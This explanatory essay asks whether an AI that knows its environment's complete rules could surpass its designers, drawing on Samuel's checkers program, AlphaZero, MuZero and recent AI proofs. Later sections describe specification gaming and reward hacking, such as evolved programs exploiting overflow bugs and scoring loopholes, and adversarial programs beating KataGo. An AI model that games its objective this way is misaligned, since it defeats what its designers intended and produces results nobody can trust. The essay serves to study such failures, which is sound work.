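# Could an AI system that fully knows its own rules outrun its designers?

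## The argument, its origin and its terms

An AI system runs in software that people write, so its builders could, at least in principle, give it a full and correct description of the surroundings in which it acts, including its own code. The developer of a computer game, for example, has the game's complete code on disk. Nobody can give a person or an animal such a description of their surroundings. A biologist can tell a hiker a great deal about a forest, but has no complete description of it to hand over.

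Several authors have argued, or come close to arguing, that an AI system that fully knows its own rules could surpass its designers. On this view, the system would work out consequences of its rules that nobody had noticed, then use them to act on its surroundings and eventually on itself. Others think knowing the rules would help much less, because the system would also need time to reason, knowledge of the current state of things and a way to observe the outside world. The disagreement took its modern form in 1960, over a program that played checkers.

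There is no canonical text for the argument. Pieced together from several authors, it goes like this:

1. People can specify a software environment completely. That is, they can describe it so that the description fixes, for every state and action it covers, what happens next (or the probabilities of what happens next).
2. A system that holds such a specification can derive consequences from it without any data from outside.
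3. Some of these consequences go beyond what the designers worked out.
4. The system is part of the environment, so the same holds of the system itself: it can derive things about its own workings that its designers did not know.

Therefore the system can gain abilities that its makers cannot match.

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) already had the core of premise 4, though the premise may look like the most recent addition. He wrote that a machine can be its own subject matter, and that people may use it to help write its own programs or "to predict the effect of alterations in its own structure".

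Critics object to each step of the argument. They say that specifications are incomplete, since a description of a program usually leaves out the hardware it runs on and the people and networks around it. Deriving the consequences of even a complete specification takes computation, often more than any computer could supply. A system's knowledge of itself also has limits, some practical and some that logicians have proved. And whatever a system deduces about its software, it still has to observe the outside world to learn what is happening there.

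### The terms, in a game of tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe can illustrate the terms. The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, such as the player writing X. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on and gets a response from, which here means the board and the player writing O. The *state* is the condition of the whole environment at one moment, for instance X in the top left corner, O just to the right of it, seven blank squares and X to move. The *rules* are the laws by which each move turns one state into the next, and they stay the same throughout the game. In tic-tac-toe, players take turns, a mark goes into a blank square and stays there, and three in a line wins.

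The *consequences* are whatever follows from the rules, whether or not anyone has worked it out. In tic-tac-toe, with the squares numbered 1 to 9 row by row from the top left, X might open in square 1 and O reply in 2. X then takes the centre, 5, and threatens to complete the diagonal at 9, so O has to block there. When X takes 7, X threatens to win at both 3 and 4, and O can block only one. O's first reply lost the game, as does any reply to a corner opening except the centre if X plays well. The rules don't state this, and a child who has just learned all of them may well lose this way.

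A *world model* is whatever inside an agent lets it predict the results of actions. A child who pictures the tic-tac-toe board with one more X on it is using one. So is a program that stores the rules and computes the next position from them. The program's model predicts the result of each move exactly, but the rules don't determine which legal move O will choose. The rules therefore completely specify the game if both players' moves count as actions, but not an environment that contains a particular opponent with particular habits.

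Tic-tac-toe is also a case where the argument does not apply. Each of the nine squares can be blank, X or O, which allows at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards, and only 5,478 of them can come up in play. A computer can go through these in a moment, and a patient person could do it on paper. Designer and machine can both know every consequence of the rules, including that good play on both sides ends in a draw. Neither can discover anything the other can't, so premise 3 requires a larger game.

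Checkers is much bigger, though its rules fit on a card. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), the IBM researcher Arthur Samuel estimated that following every possible path through the game would mean considering perhaps 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per nanosecond.

### The exchange of 1960

Samuel's paper described a checkers program that improved with practice, and the program soon became evidence in a dispute over whether machines can go beyond what people put into them. The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) attacked what he took to be the popular view that they cannot in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture that *Science* printed that May. Wiener was the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He argued that machines "can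 and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and may be both effective and dangerous as a result.

His evidence came from machines that learned to play checkers. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the machines were markedly better than the person who had programmed them, and so had escaped that person's completely effective control. He added that people who had played against the machines found originality in their unforeseen tactics and even in how the machines weighted the parts of their strategy.

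Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead, scored each resulting board, and worked backwards to the present position, assuming that the opponent would always pick the move that was worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum of features of the board, such as the balance of pieces, mobility and control of the centre. Samuel supplied the rules, a sense of direction (so that the program would press on towards a win when ahead) and a list of features that he thought were relevant to the game. He did not supply the weights, and for many features he did not know whether having more was good or bad. The program found the weights by comparing the score it first gave a position with the score it got after further play and look-ahead, and correcting the difference. Much of this practice was self-play, in which it took both sides. Samuel reported that it needed 8 or 10 hours to play better than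 its programmer, a little less than Wiener's figure.

Arthur Samuel rejected the moral that Wiener drew. His reply appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960, and its best-known passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, restates almost word for word the view that Wiener had set out to refute. Samuel argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or are "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules that the programmer also specified.

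Two men looked at the same program, and one saw originality where the other saw bookkeeping. Both can be right if we distinguish the program's rules from their consequences. Samuel encoded the rules of checkers and set the goal by fixing the sign of the piece-advantage term by hand. He noted that with the sign reversed, the program would play give-away checkers, and practice would only make it better at giving its pieces away. He also supplied the list of features because, as he admitted, nobody had a satisfactory way to make a program invent its own. "Nothing comes out which has not been put in" is a fair comment on the rules, the goal and the features.

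The weights are different because Samuel did not know them and had no practical way to find them except by letting the program play. They still followed from the rules, the goal and the features, just as the trap at squares 3 and 4 follows from the rules of tic-tac-toe. In the program's first 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at one time or another. When Samuel writes of subsidiary intentions, he in effect concedes that a programmer can write the rules of derivation without any idea what they will yield.

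Wiener came to grant the other half in *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface is dated 1963. He agreed that "in one sense" the designer builds in all the machine's unexpected intelligence, but denied that the designer therefore foresees all its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, he should have had no trouble beating his own checkers program, and for a while he could not. But someone who programs a perfect tic-tac-toe player can predict its every move and still never beat it, so failing to beat a machine does not prove that it has found something new. Wiener's inference works for checkers in 1960 because the program was far from perfect. After 28 games, one version still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner, and a player who had foreseen its habits would have had weaknesses to exploit.

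Wiener also drew the underlying distinction, writing that the rules of a game are totally different from the maxims of good play. An intelligent child can master the rules in the time it takes to read them, but may remain in great doubt about how to win.

Samuel's checkers program is weak evidence for the full conclusion. Samuel was by his own account no checkers expert, and Wiener acknowledged that with some further practice he was able to beat the program again. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* describes the program as a milestone that never lived up to its billing and left people with the false impression that computers had nothing left to achieve in checkers. Samuel's temporary losses to his own program are enough to refute the literal reading of "nothing comes out", but they fall far short of showing that a program can have abilities its makers *cannot* match.

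The argument has a gap, because premise 3 concerns what designers have not worked out, while the conclusion concerns what they are unable to equal. Wiener connected the two by appealing to speed. He allowed that people may never be able to build a machine whose behaviour they could not eventually understand. But if the machine finishes its task before anyone understands what it was doing, criticism of its methods comes too late to affect the outcome. On this view the designers' ignorance is temporary in principle but can still be decisive. This is a more modest claim than a permanent gap in ability, and easier to defend.

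Samuel never came to share Wiener's fears of automation. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field neither a myth nor a threat to man. Almost twenty years later, in a review of one of the late Wiener's older papers, Samuel (1981) still described those fears as an "almost paranoid obsession".

### Lovelace and Turing

Ada Lovelace had made Samuel's argument more than a century before him. In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed and never finished, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to perform. She also saw that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out beforehand, as long as people knew the series of operations, which is half of the distinction between rules and consequences. Turing took up a variant of her remark, that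 a machine can never take us by surprise, and answered that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect. He blamed the opposite view on the false assumption, which he thought especially common among philosophers and mathematicians, that a mind presented with a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Anyone who assumes this will see no merit in merely working out consequences. Premises 2 and 3 depend on the assumption being false, and tic-tac-toe already shows that it is.

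### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that an AI system could outrun its designers has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that the system can become better than its designers within the world they have specified, while the strong version extends this to the world at large.

The weak claim is indisputable for some games, such as chess, where today's best engines play much better than any human, including their programmers. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* starts from this fact and argues that believers in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) have drawn the wrong lesson from it. A program can simulate chess perfectly because the rules describe the game completely, but an accurate simulation of almost anything else requires a lot of outside data.

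From the start, Samuel listed definite, known rules among the conditions that made checkers a good subject for study, and he remarked that many economically important problems do not meet this condition. By 1981 he could point to the automatic factory as an example. Most people in the early 1950s, including Wiener, had expected it too soon because they did not appreciate how hard it would be to connect a computer to the real world, or how much even the most menial factory job depends on vision. An assembly-line robot with flawless control software may still be unable to find a bolt.

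Opponents are also part of the world at large. According to Wiener, Nelson could risk being bold against the continental navies because he knew how inexperienced they were. He learned this from their record in earlier battles and could not have deduced it from the rules of naval warfare.

So the strong claim needs a further premise. Perhaps people can specify enough of the outside world too, or perhaps skill acquired in a specified world carries over to the unspecified one. Or perhaps software already controls so much that mastering it would give an AI system considerable control over the outside world. None of these is absurd, but premises 1 to 4 don't support them, and neither does the example of a chess engine.

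The carry-over worried Wiener most. He thought it likely that militaries would use learning machines to decide when to launch in a push-button war. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because humanity would probably not survive enough of them to train it. It would have to train on a war game with rules that somebody had written. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might well learn to win on points at the cost of national survival.

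## How complete rules let a system learn more than its makers know

Wiener's war machine would have to train on a game instead of a real war, but a machine whose whole task is a game can train on the task itself. If it has the exact rules, it can play millions of games for the price of the electricity. It can try a move, compute exactly what would follow, take the move back and try another. The rules also determine who won, so the machine never learns from a mistaken verdict. Surgeons, by contrast, cannot operate on the same patient twice to compare two incisions, and they may wait years to find out how well the one they chose worked.

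Samuel's checkers program already had these advantages in 1959, but it could only weigh board features that Samuel had thought of, while its modern successors find their own.

### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists what its designers gave it: the rules, a way of writing boards and moves as grids of numbers, a limit on the length of games, and the typical number of legal moves, which sets the amount of random variation in play. They gave it no human games and no advice on what makes a position good.

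The program combines a neural network, which produces guesses, with a search, which checks them against the rules. The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. For any position, it returns a probability for each move (p) and a predicted result (v), from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

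To choose a move in training, the program runs 800 simulations. Each starts from the position on the board and follows a line of play through positions that earlier simulations have reached. At the first new position it stops, and the network supplies p and v. If the game is over at that point, the rules supply the true result instead. The program then adds this value to the running average of every move along the line. At each step on the way, the simulation takes the move with the highest score on this formula:

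Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times simulations have tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. C is about 1.25 and rises very slowly with N. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives the full formula for a later program that keeps AlphaZero's constants in board games.

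Suppose simulations have passed through a position 100 times, with results rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The search has chosen move A 80 times, with an average result of 0.60, and the network gives it a probability of 0.5. It has chosen move B only 4 times, with an average of 0.50, and the network gives it a probability of 0.2. A scores about 0.68 and B about 1.00, so the next simulation tries B, although B has done worse so far. Leaving the other moves aside, if B's average stays at 0.50, the search returns to A after ten more tries of B.

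After the last simulation, the program picks a move at random, in proportion to how often the simulations tried it. It plays both sides this way until the game ends with a result z. Every position from the game then becomes a training example, and the program adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here π is the share of simulations that went to each move, and c is a small constant. The first term is large when the network mispredicted the result, and the second is large when it gave a low probability to moves that the search simulated often. The last term keeps the parameters from growing too large.

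The search usually finds better moves than the network first guessed, because it uses the rules to work out the positions each line leads to. Training then brings the network's guesses closer to the search's results, so the next search starts from a better guess. Apart from the few settings that Silver and colleagues list, everything the program learns comes from the rules.

DeepMind first used this method in AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) reports that after three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A version that trained for 40 days beat the stronger AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

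AlphaZero followed in December 2017. It played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips, and overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours. Silver and colleagues held matches of 100 games at one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. Against the champion shogi program Elmo it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8, and at Go it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero must have been much better at choosing which positions to examine.

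AlphaZero's network must have found regularities that also hold in positions it never met, because it met too few to succeed by memorising. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible chess positions at 10⁴⁷, and AlphaZero's searches in training covered fewer than 10¹³ of them, even at a generous 200 moves per game. Human players already knew some of the regularities, since AlphaZero rediscovered each of the 12 openings most popular with them. Its makers could not have written down the rest, although they knew every rule from which those regularities follow. This is an example of premise 3 of the argument.

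### How much the rules add

MuZero, the later program from Schrittwieser and colleagues, had to search without the rules. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to compute the position after a move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero replaces all three uses with a learned model. One function turns the board into a set of numbers called the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a move and computes the next hidden state and any points scored. A third computes p and v. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board, because training only corrects the predictions of moves, results and points.

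MuZero equalled AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, although it had no access to the rules inside its search. The rules still helped it learn, because the games it practised on followed them exactly. They supplied the legal moves in each actual position and the final result of every game. With enough of this freely available and reliably scored practice, MuZero could learn to look ahead.

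Not having the rules matters more in messier games. In Go, the learned model performed as well as the perfect one even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as the searches in training. But on 57 Atari video games, further search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, presumably because the model was less accurate there. Errors in a learned model can build up with each simulated step, which doesn't happen when a program computes with the true rules.

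MuZero's Atari training also shows how much experience a simulator can provide. In 12 hours, it used 20 billion frames, equal to more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. A system that has to work out withheld rules from a few tries gets nothing close to this much experience.

### From written rules to code

AlphaZero's programmers had to supply its simulators. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had a language model write them instead. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in plain language and records of five randomly played games. Gemini then wrote a Python program with functions for the legal moves, the result of each move, the end of the game and the score. The researchers turned the five records into automatic tests and sent the errors back to Gemini until the program passed every test or Gemini had made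 500 attempts. A tree search then used the program to play the game, running 1,000 simulations per move.

They tested ten games, including four they had invented so that the rules could not have been in Gemini's training data. One opponent was Gemini, which had the same rules and five records but chose its moves directly. Another was the same kind of search running on the game's true code. The table gives the results for the five games without hidden information. Each side moved first half the time.

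| Game | Wins against Gemini, out of 200 | Of these, by forfeit | Against search on the true code: won / drawn / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 7.5% / 0% / 92.5% |
| Connect four | 200 | 3 | 48.5% / 0% / 51.5% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 (and 195 draws) | 0 | 0% / 100% / 0% |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe (new) | 182 | 0 | 62.5% / 0% / 37.5% |
| Generalised chess (new) | 200 | 189 | 33.5% / 36.5% / 30% |

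Gemini forfeited a game whenever it failed to produce a legal move. These forfeits account for the wins in backgammon and most of those in generalised chess, so those wins are weak evidence about strategy. Connect four and generalised tic-tac-toe are better evidence, because Gemini forfeited only 3 of those 400 games and still lost 382. Gemini had the same information in both roles, but as a player it lacked a runnable version of the rules and a search to run it. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that once a correct rule program exists, a search can play well with it without further training.

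Getting a correct program can be hard. In gin rummy, a card game with intricate scoring, Gemini's program still failed about a fifth of its tests after all 500 attempts, and the search that used it forfeited 94% of its games against a search that used the true code. The backgammon result is more puzzling, because Gemini's program got 99.93% of test transitions right, but the search that used it still lost more than nine games in ten. Lehrach and colleagues report those losses in their detailed results, yet they describe the two searches as similarly good in all five games in the table.

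A small error in a system's rules can do a lot of harm if it affects situations that often arise in competent play. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, added a tiebreak rule to a small board game. The rule decides only 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. A program that omitted the rule passed its tests with a perfect score. In 4,800 games against an opponent with the full rules, it won 40.4%, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the full rules.

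The tests missed the rule because they used random games. If a rule comes up in a fraction r of random games, the chance that it comes up in none of N games is (1 − r)^N. With r at 2.5%, the chance of missing the rule is 88% with five games and still 8% with a hundred. More examples did not help. The language models translated the rules in their instructions into code, but they did not infer the missing rule in any of the tests.

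### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero found

A program could beat people at chess by calculating more, without knowing anything about the game that they don't. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human chess concepts emerged in AlphaZero's network during training, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not have and tried to teach those concepts to people.

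The researchers searched for candidate concepts in the network's activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute for a position. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that its search had rejected. Each candidate concept was a direction in the space of activations along which the preferred line scored at least as high as the rejected lines at every step. They looked for directions that used as few of the numbers as possible.

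Candidate concepts had to pass two filters. First, examples of the concept had to help another AI agent that didn't already know it play similar positions better. Second, the concept had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. In the 2023 preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than one in fifty passed both. Many of the rejected candidates may have been noise, so these figures don't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught.

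Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names the four grandmasters who were the pupils: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. In one example position, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack the black king, and most players would capture on h5 to continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. After studying AlphaZero's moves in such positions, the grandmasters matched its moves more often than before.

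The study had only four players and no untaught comparison group, so we can't tell from it how large the effect is. It also measured agreement with AlphaZero, which is not quite the same as playing better. Even so, it would be surprising for some of the world's best players to learn anything from a few examples if AlphaZero's only advantage were speed. The result supports premise 3 but weakens the conclusion, because people can apparently learn some of what the machine found.

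How much they can acquire is unclear. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its superior play, accuracy falls to 50–65%.

### Proofs as a game with complete rules

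Mathematics is a much larger domain with complete rules, as long as the proofs are in a formal language such as Lean. In Lean, the state is whatever remains to be proved and an action is a step of reasoning. The checker either rejects the step or computes what is left to prove afterwards. An AI system can try any number of steps this way, and there is no doubt about whether it has succeeded. (The rules are complete in the sense that they fix the outcome of every step. They do not settle every mathematical statement, which Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 to be impossible for any consistent set of rules that covers arithmetic and that a machine could list.)

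In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved several famous problems with proofs that a computer could check. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximations for many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). In November OpenAI determined how many operations the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, requires in the standard model of computation.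 Andreas Maier describes that result in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026).

These results support premise 3 more strongly than any board game does. They required no new rules. The axioms fit on a page or two and anyone can read them, but nobody at OpenAI knew the results until the machines produced the proofs.

Premise 2 gets less support, because it says a system can do this without outside data. AlphaZero started from the rules alone, but today's language models have learned from an enormous amount of human mathematics. Even the origin of the fluid-flow proof's method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

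People can also learn from a proof once it exists. After OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

### Why the makers cannot predict the moves

AlphaZero's programmers know the rules of chess and every line of its code, but they can't always predict its next move. If they could, they could play as well as AlphaZero by making the moves they predicted, and they can't play that well. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this Vingean unpredictability, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had found that he could not write a convincing character much smarter than himself.

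An amateur playing AlphaZero can still be almost certain of losing without knowing how it will happen. That prediction depends only on the program's strength and its goal.

The argument is about predicting the program's moves by thought alone. Anyone with a copy of the program and a suitable computer can run it to find its next move, and can then play just as well. Doing the same work by hand would take far too long. AlphaZero examines nearly five million chess positions in a minute. A person looking at one position per second for eight hours a day would need more than five months to get through them, even without doing the network's arithmetic.

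Unpredictability does not prove superior play, since a program that moves at random is unpredictable too.

### A world model is necessary but not sufficient

AlphaZero received its world model from its programmers, and MuZero had to learn one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any sufficiently general agent must have one. Their theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can see the whole state, can get from any state to any other, and faces rules that never change. The goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Suppose that for every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Then its choices alone reveal the probability P of every transition in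 the environment, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An agent's behaviour encodes transition probabilities more accurately as the agent masters longer goals or fails less often. For example, if a transition happens half the time and an agent does at least half as well as the best possible agent on all goals of up to 101 sub-goals, its behaviour must encode that probability to within 0.1.

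The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot facing a door that sometimes sticks may aim either for the door to open at most three times in ten tries or for it to open more often, and has to commit to one goal at the start. A competent robot chooses the more likely option. By repeating this with different thresholds, an observer can work out how reliable the door is. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only pursues goals one step away does not need a world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

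The theorem shows that ability implies knowledge. The argument that an AI system could outrun its designers depends on the converse, that knowing the rules implies ability, which is false. A file containing the rules of chess is a perfect model of chess but can't play a move. An agent also has to plan, and Richens and colleagues point out that an agent that has learned a model may still fail through errors in planning. Their experiment comes close to an example of this. Agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions failed completely at some goals, yet their behaviour still yielded a model of the environment with a low average error.

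### Superhuman programs that lose to weak ones

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trains by self-play much as AlphaZero does, and it plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary won more than 97% of its games, although it does not play Go well. Go players capture stones by surrounding them, and in the adversary's best-known attack, KataGo forms a ring of stones and does not respond to the threat of capture until it is too late. Human experts have learned this attack and consistently beat superhuman Go programs with it, without a computer's help.

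KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions typical of the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that this stopped the original adversary completely. But after further training, which used 8% as much computing as the defence had, the adversary again won up to 92% of its games. Another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move, about a thousand times as many as it needs to be superhuman.

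Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo and its adversary in turn for nine rounds, each against the latest version of the other. The final KataGo rarely lost to the adversaries it had trained against, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing, beat it in 81% of games at 512 simulations per move. The ring attack also worked on a Go program they built with a different type of neural network.

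They suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself gets little practice in positions those copies never create. The rules determine the right move in those positions too, but the program has had no chance to learn it.

In another attack, which won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because a rule of Go forbids repeating an earlier position. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a map of the moves the rule currently forbids, but it still missed a consequence of the rule that a human player would have seen.

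Like KataGo, the adversaries could simulate games at will, look ahead exactly and score results with certainty. They used these abilities to search for KataGo's mistakes rather than for good moves in general, which took far less compute. A system's designers can search for its mistakes in the same way, because they have the rules too.

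## Consequences of the rules that designers did not foresee

The adversaries that beat KataGo took advantage of weaknesses in a player, not in the rules of Go, which work as people want them to. In most software the rules have weaknesses too, because the code permits things its programmers never intended. An *exploit* is a way of reaching a goal that the rules allow but the designers did not intend. AI researchers call the search for exploits specification gaming, or reward hacking when a system does it to earn a reward in training.

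### How 0 minus 1 makes 255

Suppose a computer game stores a character's health as an unsigned byte, eight binary digits that represent a whole number from 0 (00000000) to 255 (11111111). Subtracting 1 from 0 gives 255, because the subtraction borrows from a ninth digit that does not exist. Each hit removes 1 health. At the end of every turn, the game checks whether health is 0, and if it is, the character dies.

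The check works as long as characters take at most one hit per turn, as the designer expected. But if a character with 1 health takes two hits in one turn, their health drops to 0 and then wraps around to 255. The check runs at the end of the turn, when health is 255, so the character survives.

Suppose a program plays the last three turns of a level, starting with 3 health and aiming to finish with as much as possible. Each turn it can dodge, take one hit or take two, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 plans. A program that tries them all finds four that end with 255 health, whereas the designer would expect the best plan to be dodging three times, which preserves all 3 health. One of the four is to take two hits, take two more and then dodge, which changes health from 3 to 1 to 255 and leaves it there. Two other plans end with 254 and 253. The remaining 21 leave the character dead or with at most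 3 health.

The program compares only the final numbers, without using any information about what a byte is, what health is supposed to mean, or what the designer intended. The designer never pictured anyone walking into two enemies on purpose, and so never tested it.

An optimiser (a program that searches for whatever scores highest) can still miss an exploit that its search method cannot reach. Suppose it starts with the plan of dodging every turn, changes one turn at a time and keeps only the changes that raise the final health. It will never reach 255, because any single change leaves the character with 2 health or 1. Trying every plan would find the exploit, but this soon becomes impossible as the number of turns grows. With three choices per turn, 40 turns allow about 12 billion billion plans.

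### What evolved in simulated worlds

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 cases in which evolution inside a computer surprised the people running it. Many date from the 1990s, and the programs were far simpler than today's AI systems. In digital evolution, a program copies candidate solutions with random changes, scores each one with a formula called the fitness function and breeds from the best. The candidates run in their environment many thousands of times but receive no description of it.

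In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like crawling, and scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and moved by falling over. Some added a somersault to travel further. The score included any movement, even falling, so Sims had to let the creatures settle before scoring began.

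Robert Feldt's case from 1997 resembles that of the health byte. Feldt wanted to evolve control software that would stop an aircraft smoothly as its hook caught a cable on the deck of an aircraft carrier. Programs scored higher for keeping the forces on the plane and its pilot low. Almost at once, evolution produced programs with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. These programs braked with enormous force. The number for that force was too large for the memory that the simulator reserved for it, so it sometimes rolled over to zero, and the simulator then recorded a landing with no force.

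Also in 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One evolved program won many games by opening with a move on a very distant square. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. The rules allowed the move because the board had no edge, but the win depended on the limited memory of the computers running the programs.

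The fourth case bears most directly on premise 3, that some consequences go beyond what the designers worked out. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game Q\*bert to maximize the game's score. After the player completed the first level in a particular sequence, the game kept awarding points instead of moving on to the next level. The score reached nearly a million, compared with an earlier best of around 24,000. Even after decades of play, the game's original developers had not known of the bug, although they had worked on a different version. Lehman and colleagues could not explain why the bug happens.

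Some of the surprises were valid solutions rather than cheats. One team evolved ways for a six-legged robot to walk with damaged legs. The team included the case in which no foot touches the ground, assuming that walking this way was impossible, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. In another experiment, an evolved circuit relied on physical effects that its designer had not modelled.

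The collection doesn't show how common such surprises are, because Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories from 90 submissions. It does show that people can write every rule of a small world and still be wrong about what the rules permit. It gives less support to the idea that *knowing* the rules leads a system to exploits, because the evolved creatures knew nothing about their simulator and evolution found the faults by trial and error. Once the researchers had watched an exploit, they could usually understand and fix it.

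Fixing one exploit may only expose another. William Punch used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a model that physicists had checked thoroughly. The winning arrangement put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model and ran the search again, but the new winner broke a different law of physics, and they gave up on the collaboration.

### People who take games apart

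Some people look for exploits as a hobby. A speedrun is an attempt to finish a video game as fast as possible. As Karnofsky describes in *Tool-assisted speedrunning*, the maker of a tool-assisted speedrun assembles it frame by frame instead of playing in real time, using an emulator, a program that imitates the original console. The emulator holds the game's machine code and the console's entire memory, so its user can look up anything in the game. The user can also go back to an earlier frame and try a different button, much as AlphaZero's search can take back a move.

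Super Mario 64 is a very long game, but a tool-assisted run finishes it in under five minutes. In Mega Man 2, the makers of one run found that pressing left and then right in the first possible frame makes certain flying enemies disappear. That run took one enthusiast years of work, with help from players in Japan, and beat the previous record by 28.21 seconds. Later runs have saved about another minute. Karnofsky guesses that some speedruns have taken more time to make than the games themselves.

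Gwern Branwen's essay *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* explains the method. Players see walls, speed limits and levels that they must complete in order, but the game consists of bits in memory and code that changes them, and a wall is only a pattern in those bits. Someone who thinks about the memory instead of the walls may notice that overloading it gives the character practically infinite speed or moves the character straight to the end. Gwern calls this seeing through an abstraction. An abstraction layer is a level of description, such as program, machine code or circuit, that hides the level beneath it. In the earlier example, "health" belongs to the upper layer and the eight binary digits to the lower one. The jump from 0 to 255 is ordinary arithmetic for a byte, although it makes no sense as a change in health.

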